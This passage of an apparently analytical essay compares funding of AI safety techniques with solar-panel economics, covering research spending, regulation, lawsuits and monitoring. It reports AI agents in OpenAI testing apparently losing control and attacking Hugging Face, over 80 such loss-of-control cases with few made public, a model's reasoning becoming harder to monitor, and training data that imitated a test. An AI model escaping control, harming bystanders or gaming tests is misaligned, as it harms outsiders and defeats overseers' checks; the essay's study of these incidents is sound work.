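Methods that change or inspect a model mostly came from research, while methods that monitor its behavior over time came more from failures in deployment. Research and deployment also help each other. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study of whether an automated auditor's tests are harder to distinguish from ordinary use when the auditor has real deployment resources, which require a deployed product.

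### Research, use and the next dollar

The rule for the next dollar favours research on a safety technique when the cost of doubling the technique's cumulative use, divided by the stock of past research on it ($K$), is greater than $a/b$, the ratio of the exponents on use and research. Safety research is a young field, so $K$ is probably small. Suppose it is $1 billion, and that doubling use would cost a funder $5 billion. Research is then the better choice for any $a/b$ below 5, which includes both ratios estimated for solar panels, 0.4 and 3. If doubling use cost only $1 billion, the better choice would depend on which estimate is right.

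No one has estimated $a$ or $b$ for a safety technique, and even $K$ depends on what one counts. Grants to safety organisations are the easiest part to add up, but they leave out the pay and computing budgets of safety teams inside AI companies, and much of the other work that makes models safer. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At an assumed $100 an hour for ten weeks, their labour cost $6 million, which a total of research grants would not include. OpenAI says monitoring its newest model takes significant compute, and whether that counts as research is debatable.

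Comparing safety research with total AI spending has a similar problem, because the total includes the data centres that serve customers. Research on making models more capable is a closer comparison, though some projects, such as training a model to follow instructions for longer, count as both kinds of research.

A subsidy for extra use also makes less sense for AI than it did for panels. AI companies are already expanding use at their own expense, so an outside funder would mostly pay for requests that would have happened anyway. The OpenAI cases suggest that observation would be a better use of the money. METR spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits on its investigation. The result was an account of the attack that didn't come from the company responsible, rather than more use or a new technique.

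### Rules as a source of demand

Governments raised demand for solar panels with subsidies, and they can create demand for safety techniques by making it illegal or expensive to operate without them. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Audit requirements, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, create demand for evidence that safeguards work.

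Whether such rules reward better techniques depends on what they measure. A guaranteed price per unit of electricity paid more to owners of better panels, but a pass-or-fail standard does not reward exceeding it. If the law requires a classifier to stop 95% of a set of harmful requests, a developer will prefer one that stops 95% at 1% extra compute over one that stops 99% at 2%. The rule could still lower safety overhead, because the developer will keep looking for ways to reach 95% with less compute. The danger is a technique that passes the test and does little else, like the training data in the automated study that imitated a test. An auditor can reduce that risk by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

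METR has proposed a more demanding check, according to the news site The Decoder. After a serious incident, outside investigators would examine what caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. This would reward effective fixes over ineffective ones. Such investigations depend heavily on access. In METR's own investigation, OpenAI decided which dates to cover and could redact non-public information, though METR says it redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits it weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. A legal duty to admit investigators would ease that pressure.

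Courts may also create demand. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The state wants the court to require monitoring and secure testing and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 known incidents the attorney general cites counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, half the value of the credits METR used to investigate one of them. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. For a company of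 OpenAI's size, the required changes to its testing would probably matter more than the fine.

### Changing models, unwilling buyers and secret methods

A solar manufacturer that learns to handle thin wafers keeps that skill when it changes its cell design, but a safety technique can become less effective when the underlying model changes. OpenAI had years of earlier models on which to develop its monitors, yet its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra was better aligned on most other measures.

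That matters because a company can learn only from the failures it sees. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. That prediction may be too gloomy, since outsiders can detect a break-in without reading any model's reasoning, as Hugging Face did.

Deploying a safeguard for a long time doesn't guarantee protection either. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those chats don't count as experience with the technique, because the classifiers never checked them.

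The market for safety is also weaker than the market for electricity. A household can read its panels' output on a meter, but an AI customer notices wrongful refusals and rarely sees the attacks that a safeguard prevented. Safety failures can harm bystanders too, as OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face, and bystanders can't respond by switching to a safer supplier.

Secrecy also limits what the AI industry can learn from use. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in testing but made only 27 public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that cites NBC News. If an AI developer hides a failure, its rivals may repeat it and harm people outside the industry, whereas a solar panel maker that hides its machine settings raises its rivals' costs a little. Developers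 have good reasons to keep some details private, such as unfixed software flaws. But Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI had published one, so each failure kept secret may leave others undiscovered.
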